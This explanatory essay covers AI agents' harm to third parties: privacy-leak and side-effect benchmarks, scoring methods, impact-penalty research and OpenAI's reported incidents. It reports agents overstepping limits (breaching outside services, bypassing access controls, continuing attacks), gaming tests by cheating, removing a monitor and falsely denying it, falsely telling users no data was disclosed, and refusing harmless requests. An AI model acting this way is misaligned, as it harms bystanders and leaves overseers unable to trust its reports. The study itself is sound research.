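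There is some reason to expect that they do, because developers hear complaints from users but rarely from people like Priya. In the same tests, agents leaked 17% of credit-card details and 29% of social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. Much of what a mailbox contains about other people is ordinary information like bookings and preferences. Agents were also relatively careful with medical information, so they may be less likely to disclose Priya's chemotherapy than the name of her holiday hotel.

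*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes situations involving data that concerns several people, such as group photos and meeting notes, and asks models questions about them. Of the eight open models tested, all fairly old, six recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at identifying those affected besides the main subject. Five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing would be appropriate. This last result is hard to interpret because the right answer was always no, so a model that always answered no would have scored well.

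A model's answers to questions may also not predict what it does as an agent. Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that questioning models makes them look more careful than they are, but their figures for actual behaviour are identical to their task-success rates, which looks like a mistake. The paper's privacy scores support the conclusion for GPT-4o, which gave the careful answer 92% of the time but avoided leaks in only 64% of tasks. The two Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested.

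Researchers have paid little attention to people in Priya's position. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people besides their main user. They counted 123 roles that such people played, and only eight were those of someone whose information happened to be in the user's mail, files or other data. The consent tools that researchers had built mostly deal with cameras and microphones, for example by filtering out bystanders' voices. The review's counts don't measure how often each harm occurs.

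Evidence from real use is even scarcer. Apart from the 53 user images that OpenAI's agents posted, one of the few examples comes from *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), which used an AI model to search agents' public posts for personal details about their owners. In one post, an agent mentioned its owner's rants about how loudly their partner breathed and the owner's remark about sometimes fantasising about living alone. The agent may have made this up, but if it didn't, the partner had even less say over the disclosure than the owner did.

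### Privacy instructions and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be discreet. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues added an instruction that explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples, leakage fell from 10–46% of tasks to 6–18%. Task success also fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests, such as commenting on a post. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that privacy instructions tended to make the models they tested write messages that shared everything or nothing.

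Goel and Gurevych had better results with three newer models. One of their instructions was to name the recipient, and what that recipient could appropriately know, before writing anything. With it, agents leaked information in 16% of the tasks they didn't refuse, down from 52%, and the share of messages that included everything necessary rose from 63% to 86%. Two other instructions had similar effects. One of the three models had refused 42% of its tasks without any instruction, so it had a lot of room to improve. Still, the result suggests that agents can be both discreet and useful, since working out what a recipient needs helps with both.

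A separate filter did much worse. When another AI model removed private details from each finished message, leakage fell from 38% to 10% of all tasks, but the share of complete messages fell from 63% to 23%. The filter had no information about the task, so it also deleted details the recipient needed. In Tom's email, it might have removed Priya's name, leaving the others unsure who couldn't come.

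How much withholding a private fact hurts a task depends on whether the task needs it. Tom's task didn't, but in the 200 negotiations between agents in *MAGPIE* (2025), withholding private information makes it harder for the parties to reach a deal. According to *PiSAs* (2026), *MAGPIE* attaches a penalty to each private item but doesn't record who may appropriately receive it. It therefore can't distinguish telling Priya's doctor from telling her client.

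Someone also has to add the instruction. Tom would get no obvious benefit from adding it, since his meetings get moved either way, and Priya can't add it because the agent isn't hers. An operator could add it for all its users with almost no effort. Having the agent ask Tom before it sends anything would protect Priya only if he considered her interests when he read the draft.

Tom could also ask the agent whether it had disclosed anything personal, but the answer might be wrong. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which agents browsing the web had revealed something about their users. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. If Tom's agent gave him the same assurance about Priya, he would have even less reason to check his sent emails.

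## What end-of-task checks and safety tests record and miss

Developers judge agents largely by how many tasks they finish. A program or an AI model checks each attempt at the end, and in training the same check often determines which behaviour is reinforced. Harm to a third party affects the score only if the check measures it.

### Four ways to score a task

Suppose an agent gets Ana a place in a full pilates class. Along the way, it cancels a stranger's booking, emails 50 other members to ask if they would give up their places, loads the timetable 10,000 times, and tells the front desk that Ana's friend Ben can't come because he is in rehab.

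Coding tasks usually end with a test suite, a set of small programs that each check one thing. A suite for Ana's booking might check that she has exactly one place and that it is in the right class. It would detect the stranger's loss only if somebody had written a test for it. Test suites can protect outsiders when developers have already written tests for what those people need. The suite of a shared software library, for example, checks features that many other programs rely on, so an agent that breaks one of them fails. But the suite doesn't measure the hours a maintainer spends reviewing the change.

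On web tasks, the check often tests whether a page shows a particular result, such as the word "confirmed" next to Ana's name. The page would look the same whether or not the agent had harmed anyone.

A stricter method compares the whole database at the end of the task with a reference copy of what it should contain. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of side effects in office work, describes τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, as working this way. The stranger's missing booking would make the two copies differ, and the agent would fail. The emails and page loads would not appear in the booking records, and Ben's rehab would appear only if the front desk typed it in. The comparison also misses harm that is over by the end of the task. An agent that holds three restaurant tables all afternoon and then releases two leaves the same final records as one that books a single table.

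An AI model that grades the transcript, the record of the agent's actions, could detect all four harms, but only if its instructions cover harm to outsiders. The instructions in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* did not. Because a transcript covers only the agent's side, it also includes the 10,000 page loads but not whether the gym's website slowed down for anyone.

The attack on Hugging Face is an extreme example of how little a score can reveal. The agents were taking a very hard cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read online about a stricter version of the test and believed that the answer alone would not pass. Many continued the attack for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's own version didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack didn't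 raise their scores.

### Side effects of harmless instructions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* scores the task and the side effects separately. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and for each one the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised. A program then takes everything the agent changed and removes what was on the list:

$$CD=W\setminus A .$$

$W$ is the set of changes the agent made, and $A$ is the set of authorised changes plus a few bookkeeping changes. The changes in $W$ that are not in $A$ are collateral damage, $CD$.

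Every task contains a trap. In one, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent goes beyond the request if it also comments on the linked internal ticket. In another, the user asks it to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now several versions old, tried each task once. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Success rates were a poor guide to which models were careful. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

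The paper's headline result is that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That figure includes 45 ambiguous tasks that had no goal except to ask first, and the scoring program counted every attempt at them as a success, including wild guesses. On the 156 clear tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, while the published totals imply that about 35% of failed runs did. Success on a clear request was therefore fairly good evidence that the agent had made no unauthorised changes. Most of the trouble came from ambiguous requests, where the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an instruction to ask.

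Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common when records were linked, as in a recurring meeting or an email with a matching ticket (21–22% of runs, compared with 9–11% of the others). Real offices have many linked records but fewer deliberate traps.

Which changes count as authorised is partly a matter of opinion. Three outside annotators reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with the program on 72 of them. The annotators disagreed among themselves about some other changes.

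The researchers also made three of the models confirm before acting. This cut unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but lowered the success rate by 13–17 percentage points. A benchmark that recorded only success would therefore have ranked the more careful agents lower and given developers a reason to remove the confirmation step.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap for coding agents. An AI model made small changes to existing coding tasks, keeping the requests harmless, until an agent both completed the task and caused a particular harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. In one task, the agent has to add the contents of one file to another and renumber the lines. The altered version also requires that running the script again not add the same lines twice. The agent achieves this by emptying the source file, which the user did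 not ask it to change.

The search produced 1,046 such tasks, and the researchers kept the 150 that AI judges rated highest. They then tested four stronger agents that were not used in the search. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. The share of tasks completed with the harm ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

We can learn almost nothing about ordinary use from these rates, because every task had already led an agent to cause harm. They do show that stronger agents make many of the same harmful mistakes while completing nearly all the tasks. Chen and colleagues also check for only one harm per task, so an agent that left the source file alone but damaged something else would still count as safe.

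Giving agents new capabilities can increase both their success and their side effects. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models with harmless "skills", which are packaged instructions for a type of work. Accuracy on one set of tasks rose by 2.7 to 10 percentage points, but the agents also took more unsafe actions. When the researchers let the skills evolve in response to harmless feedback, both usefulness and unsafe actions increased. In the part of the study that used harmful requests, nearly half of the runs that became unsafe once the agent had a skill broke a safety rule without completing the request. A check for completed harm would have missed those runs.

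None of these three benchmarks gives a separate total for what third parties lose. *VeriHarm-Bench* counts damage to files, permissions and data without recording whose they are, and the emptied file in its example may well have belonged to the user. The privacy benchmarks also give no separate total for third parties. *Task Success Is Not Enough* comes closest, because it records whether an unauthorised change reached anyone outside the workspace, which happened in 7.6% of runs. The paper compares itself with six other agent benchmarks and finds that none fully measures this.

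Damage outside the workspace is different from harm to a third party. The benchmark counts a colleague's lost meeting as internal damage, even though the colleague is a third party to the person who gave the instruction. It also counts a second reply to a customer as external damage, even when the reply is harmless.

The scoring rules also leave out some kinds of harm. The program ignores actions that only read data, so an agent could load a calendar 10,000 times and still pass. It checks which fields the agent changed, so an authorised email that mentioned Ben's rehab would also pass. If the user authorises something that hurts a stranger, the definition of collateral damage excludes the stranger's loss.

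### Tests with nobody to harm

These benchmarks run in simulated environments, which makes them cheap, repeatable and safe. The simulated inboxes and calendars contain names, but no real people read the emails or miss the meetings.

Test environments hide almost all of the delay that agents' requests cause other users. In the earlier queue example, the agents slowed everyone down because the server was already busy. A test copy of that server has no other users, so the agents' requests take about 12 milliseconds each and delay nobody else, however many of them are unnecessary. An agent trained in such an environment has no incentive to send fewer.

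Tests also usually start each task from a fresh copy of the environment, which hides harm that builds up across tasks. If 700 agents each email the same professor in separate runs, each run records only one polite email, not the 700 that would fill the professor's inbox in real use.

Connecting a test to the real internet exposes real people to the agents' actions, but doesn't make the score include their losses. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security test with open internet access. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* mentions no evidence of resulting harm.

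### Scoring what other people lose

A better test would compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Comparing records from before and after the task isn't enough. Suppose a class has one free place, and the agent books it for Ana at eleven. Omar tries to book it at noon and can't. Meanwhile, Lena drops out of another class because she has a cold. If the agent had done nothing, Omar would have got the place, and Lena would still have dropped out.

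| | Before the task | After the task | Afterwards, if the agent had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | Not booked | Not booked | Booked |
| Lena | Booked | Not booked | Not booked |

A before-and-after comparison blames the agent for Lena's missing booking and overlooks Omar's loss. Comparing the last two columns gets both right. If $u_j$ is how well things turn out for person $j$, the loss the agent causes them is

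$$L_j=u_j(\text{agent does nothing})-u_j(\text{agent acts}).$$

Testers can simulate what happens both with and without the agent, while in real life only one of the two occurs. If the simulated people behave partly at random, testers have to run each version many times. Suppose Omar gets a place in 60% of runs without the agent and 45% with it, a loss of 15 percentage points. With 100 independent runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the estimate is still rough. Testers could run each version several hundred times, or reduce the noise by using the same random events in both.

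This baseline counts ordinary competition as harm, since any agent that gets Ana the last place takes it from somebody. Testers can separate competition from harm by adding a third version, in which an agent follows the booking rules and takes only what Ana needs. If Omar loses 12 points with that agent and 15 with the one under test, only 3 points come from the tested agent's method. Designers who put an impact penalty into an agent's objective also have to choose a baseline.

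The simulation also needs bystanders whom the agent's actions can harm. Omar can be a simple program that tries to book at noon. Other simulated members might lose 20 seconds to each unwanted email, so the 50 emails in Ana's case would take up about 17 minutes of their time in total. Simulated visitors to the website would supply the traffic that makes extra requests harmful.

Testers should report these losses next to the success rate instead of subtracting them from it, because a single total could hide a stranger's loss behind Ana's gain. Reporting the largest loss to any one person also helps, because losing 17 minutes spread over 50 people is different from one person losing a place they had waited months for.

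Tests with simulated bystanders can record only the losses that somebody programmed. Disclosure is especially hard to score, because nobody can say how large a loss to assign Ben when the front desk learns about his rehab. It would probably be better to record who learned about it and whether they needed to know.

Logging every outgoing request works in real use as well as in tests. An operator can route an agent's emails, web requests and uploads through one point and record where and when each one goes. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) do something similar in a sandbox. A gateway between the agent and its tools records every call and its result. Programs then use those records and the environment's final state to decide whether a specified violation happened. Most of their tests involve attackers, but the same kind of record would suit harmless tasks.

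For Ana's booking, the log would list the 50 recipients and all 10,000 page loads. An operator that combined the logs of all its agents could notice that 700 of them were writing to the same professor. The log wouldn't show how busy the gym's website was or how the recipients felt about the emails. Somebody would also still have to read the log.

### OpenAI's search of its own records

OpenAI's review of its agents' activity on outside services is the largest published attempt to find such effects afterward. A week after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) reported only a small number of other cases. The agents had used exposed login details to access four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

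OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later as a result of agents using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Such strategies can cause problems that security teams don't normally look for, so by September the company was looking for more than break-ins.

*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* reports that the activity OpenAI has described includes bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands, and accessing the internals of running software. It also includes what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents post information on other people's sites, sometimes altering what was there and leaving the owners to clean up. The edits to the teacher's chemistry wiki fit that description. Fortune (2026)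 reports that agents exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa, and those messages probably fit it too.

OpenAI began its review with cases where its agents might have bypassed a third party's security or made an online service less available, and cases where they had harmed a site or service. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company said it was prioritizing cases by type and severity of impact, and also examining lower-severity abuse such as spam-like activity. It has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

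This order is sensible for finding break-ins, but it gives low priority to lost time and attention. A few stray posts on one wiki do little harm, but the same posts on thousands of sites might do more harm in total than a break-in that exposed only public data. A review that ranks cases one at a time could easily miss that.

OpenAI first said it had notified dozens of third parties. The number had passed 100 by 26 September, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That seems to be the latest published count, and OpenAI expected to send more notices. It isn't a count of victims, because OpenAI also alerts organisations when it can't tell whether they meant the information its agents accessed to be public, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

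On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, but in 53 instances agents had uploaded user-provided images to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. OpenAI had most of the images removed and was working on the rest. These users count as third parties here because the agents were not working for them, and anyone else in the images was even further removed from the agents' work. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed unexpected interactions with several US government sites that day.

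The search covers around 50 petabytes of records. AI systems pick out possible cases, and people then examine the evidence. According to TechSpot, the computing takes roughly 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million for a month. Few operators could pay that, although a simple log of outgoing requests would be much smaller than a full record of what the agents did. The AI filter may also miss kinds of harm that nobody has described to it.

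OpenAI is working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face incident, so it will reach the oldest cases last, when the affected sites may no longer have their own records. Even in fairly recent cases, the people concerned found out months later. An agent got round restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it in September.

The review covers research and evaluation runs, so it provides little evidence about agents that customers run themselves, as Bird did. The notices also don't give a rate of harm. Calculating one would require the number of runs and a rough estimate of how many cases the search missed.

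A company can also have records without understanding them. According to OpenAI's August account, one of its teams saw an agent in late May using the message board that agents had improvised on the company's systems, and also saw some forbidden internet access. Heavy agent activity then caused the outage in early July, and the leaders who handled it did not know what that team had seen.

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, including behaviour that does not resemble a security incident. Until one exists, differences between companies' disclosures may reflect how thoroughly they looked and what they chose to publish more than how their agents behaved.

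### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it did takes far less work than searching petabytes of records, and it sometimes works. Bird, for example, learned about the cancelled place from his agent's own message.

An agent's own account of its actions can also be false. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*, reports two incidents in which OpenAI's coding agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. One agent falsely denied having removed a monitor. Some agents in *AgentTell* wrongly assured users that they had disclosed nothing personal. These examples don't show how often agents conceal harm to third parties.

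An admission is therefore much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose agents harm a third party in 10 tasks out of 100, admit it in 6 of those, and never admit to harm they didn't cause. The other 94 reports deny harm, and 4 of those denials are false. A denial thus lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 4%, which is useful but not reassuring if the harm is serious. If users give bad ratings to agents that admit harm, and training cuts admissions from 6 to 1, then 9 of 99 denials are false. The probability of harm after a denial is then about 9%, barely below the 10% it was before asking.

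Testers can measure this by asking the agent specific questions and comparing its answers with the log. "List everyone you contacted and every record you changed that doesn't belong to Ana" is better than "Did you cause any problems?", which invites a vague no, because it has a correct answer and a program can count the omissions. In real use, the operator could attach the log's list of recipients to the agent's summary, so that the user wouldn't have to rely on the agent for it. The agent could still explain why it wrote to them.

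An agent's written reasoning may reveal more than its final report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats such reasoning as evidence about what caused an incident, citing an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". But Feng and colleagues note that most deployed agent systems let outsiders see the agent's actions and replies, not its reasoning.

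Even an honest agent can't report a loss it doesn't know about. When the agent took the last place at eleven, Omar had not yet tried to book, and the gym's records gave no sign that he would.

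## Training agents to take account of people outside the task

An agent that knows its action would harm a stranger still needs a reason to avoid it. Researchers were looking for ways to give agents that reason before AI agents could send email. They first tried penalizing an agent for the changes it made to its surroundings, and later tried including other people's interests in its objective.

### Charging an agent for its impact

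*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes side effects as a general problem in designing agents. In its example, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because under that reward even a tiny gain in speed justifies a lot of damage elsewhere. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but the robot can also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

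They proposed an impact penalty, which charges the agent for changing its surroundings without listing the changes in advance. In its general form, the agent maximises

$$R-\beta\,d(s,s'),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state of the world and $s'$ is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The function $d$ measures how different the two are, and $\beta$ is the price of each unit of difference.

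Suppose the direct route earns the robot 10 points and causes 1.5 units of difference, while a detour earns 8 points and causes 0.5. The robot takes the detour once $\beta$, the penalty per unit of difference, is above 2. If $\beta$ is above 16, the penalty for the detour is more than the 8 points it earns, so the robot does nothing. The designer has to choose a $\beta$ between 2 and 16, and this range will be different for the next task.

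Choosing $d$ is harder. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the room. Two later methods avoid some of this difficulty by measuring what the agent can still do.

Relative reachability charges an agent for making states of the world harder for it to reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the penalty for one state when actions have predictable results. The average over all states is

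$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\max\left(0,\ \gamma^{n'_i}-\gamma^{n_i}\right).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach state $i$ from its current state, $n'_i$ is the number it would need from the baseline, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant states count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a state that is 5 steps away from the baseline but 8 steps away from the current state adds 0.16 to the sum. If the agent can no longer reach that state, it adds 0.59.

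Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, uses a set of $n$ extra goals that have nothing to do with the task. The penalty for taking action $a$ is

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could pursue goal $i$ after that action, $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is how well it could do so after a moment of inaction, and $\lambda$ is the price. Randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent side effects in some simple problems. Because the formula uses absolute values, the agent also pays for becoming more capable. Collecting other people's access keys would therefore cost it something, whereas relative reachability charges only for losses.

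### When the baseline is wrong

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the state of the world when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalized for any departure from this baseline would resist changes made by anyone else. An agent managing a shared calendar, for example, would gain by undoing changes a colleague made after it started.

A better baseline, as in tests with simulated bystanders, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, such as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a sensible default and leave open how to choose one.

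Their own method starts from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. It gives the agent an extra reward for keeping such future tasks possible:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{n_i}.$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task will be to reach state $i$, and $\beta$ now measures how much future tasks matter. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before then.

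In this form, the reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In one test environment, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can't do any future task involving that dish. The agent therefore took a longer route to its goal to remove the sushi from the belt. An agent without the extra reward left the sushi alone.

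Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by replacing $\gamma^{n_i}$ with the smaller of $\gamma^{n_i}$ and $\gamma^{n'_i}$. The agent then gets no reward for saving options that would have disappeared anyway. They compared four versions, including one that rewarded the agent for being able to return to its starting state. The table shows the average number of incidents per attempt.

| Extra reward | Took the sushi | Broke a vase | Pushed a box into a corner |
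|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to an earlier state failed in the box-pushing task because every route to the goal involved a move that the agent couldn't fully undo. The agent lost that reward whichever way it pushed the box, so it took the shortest route.

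The starting point of the comparison also matters. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation usually compare each action with doing nothing from that point on. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the expected damage when it opens the door, but after that the comparison assumes the vase will break, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, an agent that has reserved three restaurant tables has no reason to release two of them, because they would stay reserved if it did nothing.

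Using inaction since the start of the task as the baseline solves this problem, but it can create another if the agent is penalized for every difference from that baseline. For example, an agent rewarded for renewing a membership could collect the reward and then cancel the renewal to avoid the penalty, since the membership would have lapsed if the agent had done nothing.

All these results come from small grid worlds, which have far fewer possible states than the internet. Even there, the exact version of the future-tasks method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes to push around. An approximation using a neural network worked fairly well, reducing side effects in that puzzle from 3 to about 1 per attempt.

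### Low impact is not consideration

An impact penalty such as relative reachability could have helped in Melbourne. Bird's agent could not put the stranger back on the waitlist, so the penalty would have applied to the cancellation if the agent's model of the booking system included the waitlist and represented the change as permanent.

For many other harms, the penalty under relative reachability would be far too small. An agent that floods a website for an hour leaves almost every state reachable once the traffic stops, so the hour that other visitors lost hardly affects the penalty. An agent that pockets the only key to a shared room also incurs only a small penalty, even while people are locked out, because the formula covers only what the agent itself can reach, and the agent can still return the key at any time.

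Penalties for side effects can also be too large. A penalty based only on how much an action changes would treat spam the same as a job offer the recipient was hoping for, because neither email can be unsent. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this when they described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities. If everyone likes a side effect, they wrote, there is no need to avoid it.

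Measuring an agent's power has a similar flaw. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions could convey about the future state of its surroundings. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only choose whether to press it. An agent whose every move somebody writes down has a great deal of empowerment, even if it affects nothing else.

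The advantage of all these measures is that the designer doesn't have to know who else is there or what they want. For the same reason, the measures can't distinguish a loss from a gain, or a serious loss from a trivial one.

### Including other people's interests

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for how well others can do after it has finished. At the end of its task, the agent receives

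$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

The first part is the agent's ordinary reward $r_1$, which is all it receives before the end. Each $V$ represents something another person might want, and $V(s')$ is how well that person can expect to do from the final state $s'$. The agent may not know who will come next, so it weights each $V$ by its probability $P(V)$. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count.

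In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key, then leave. The agents lost a point for every step, and the second agent lost another 100 if it couldn't finish. Because both were active at once, the first agent received a share of the second's reward throughout instead of only at the end. The researchers kept $\alpha_1$ at 1 and varied $\alpha_2$.

| Weight on the other agent ($\alpha_2$) | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
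|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second agent, it left with the key. Returning the key lost it 1 point and saved the second agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second agent use the key first. This lost the first agent 8 points and gained the second agent 8, so the higher weight produced no overall benefit.

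The result shows that an agent can avoid the most wasteful harms without valuing strangers as highly as its principal. The researchers chose the 100-point loss, though, so considering strangers may usually require a greater sacrifice.

A high weight on one person can hurt another. In a second example, a garden lay on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner lost 20 points if anyone walked through it. The agent walked around the garden when the owner had a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which also forced a third agent to take the long way.

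The formula rewards an agent for helping others and for not harming them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried replacing $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and the value of $V$ at the start, so the agent loses points for making people worse off but gains none for making them better off. This version seems closer to what a stranger can reasonably expect of somebody else's booking agent.

Either version requires a lot of knowledge. Bird's agent would have had to know that a real person was first in the queue and how much that person wanted the class compared with Bird. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could learn this by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but don't attempt it. They warn that if the estimates are wrong, an agent may seem to protect people's wellbeing when it doesn't. People's gains and losses may also be on different scales, so even correct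 estimates can be hard to compare.

The formula can also give the agent a reason never to finish. If the penalty for its effect on others comes only at the end, the agent may prefer to keep going. A penalty for every step can remove this incentive, as it did in the experiments. The formula also depends on whoever sets the coefficients wanting them above zero. The owner of the first agent in the factory, for example, loses a point and gains nothing by setting $\alpha_2$ to 0.1.

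### Judging others by oneself

An agent may not need to learn what others want if they want the same things it does. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took this approach. Their agent imagines swapping places with another one and estimates how good that position would be by its own standards. It then learns to maximise a weighted average,

$$w\,(\text{own value})+(1-w)\,(\text{own value after swapping places}),$$

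where $w$ is its selfishness. At $w=1$, this is ordinary learning from its own reward.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat. They could hurt each other by colliding, and the robot earned a point for every step it survived. Selfish robots hurt the cat more often and survived longer, because the cat was the only danger and it left the room when injured. Someone who judged the robots only by their survival would therefore have preferred the selfish ones. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but they eventually found ways to survive without hurting the cat.

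In a second test, a robot divided nine batteries between itself and a human, and each battery was worth less to whoever already had several. The division was most even when the robot gave itself and the human equal weight. A robot with a selfishness of 0.25 kept fewer batteries than it left for the human.

This method doesn't need a list of other people's wishes, but it works only where those wishes resemble the agent's own. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat would not. A language-model agent that can read 1,000 emails in a few minutes might conclude this way that 40 unwanted emails are no burden to a professor. The researchers suggest letting others signal when they have been badly affected, which would require a way to get their complaints to the agent.

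The experiments also made it unusually easy for the robot to notice others, because the program gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight. But on a booking website, the people an agent might harm may appear only as ID numbers, or not at all.

### Written principles for language models

Language models start with much of the knowledge that the grid-world agents lacked. Their training text includes complaints about queue-jumpers, apologies for gossiping and forum rules against spam, so a model can often predict what a stranger would mind. These predictions are a rough substitute for the values $V$ in the formula for considerate agents, but they don't determine $\alpha_2$, the weight the agent gives to those values. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice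 unethical.

Developers try to train agents to consider people outside the task, partly by using written principles. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution, a long description of how Claude should behave, to create training data and rank responses. Unlike ordinary user approval, such a ranking can favour a considerate action even if no user would have noticed the difference.

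*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should consider. Third parties belong to the second group. When Claude negotiates for someone, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent their interests. If a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

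The constitution has several standards that apply closely to side effects. It holds Claude to a higher standard for unrequested actions than for instructed ones, and treats harm Claude causes directly as worse than harm someone else causes with Claude's help. It also gives more weight to harm that is severe, hard to reverse or widespread. Cancelling a stranger's place was worse by all three standards because it was unrequested, direct and irreversible.

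Another passage recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same request, because Claude's choice of response is more like a policy than a single decision. The passage is mainly about requests that some people might misuse, but the exercise would also help with small harms that add up, such as many agents each sending a polite email to the same professor.

OpenAI's Model Spec has treated side effects mainly as a matter of working carefully. OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects as one of several ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

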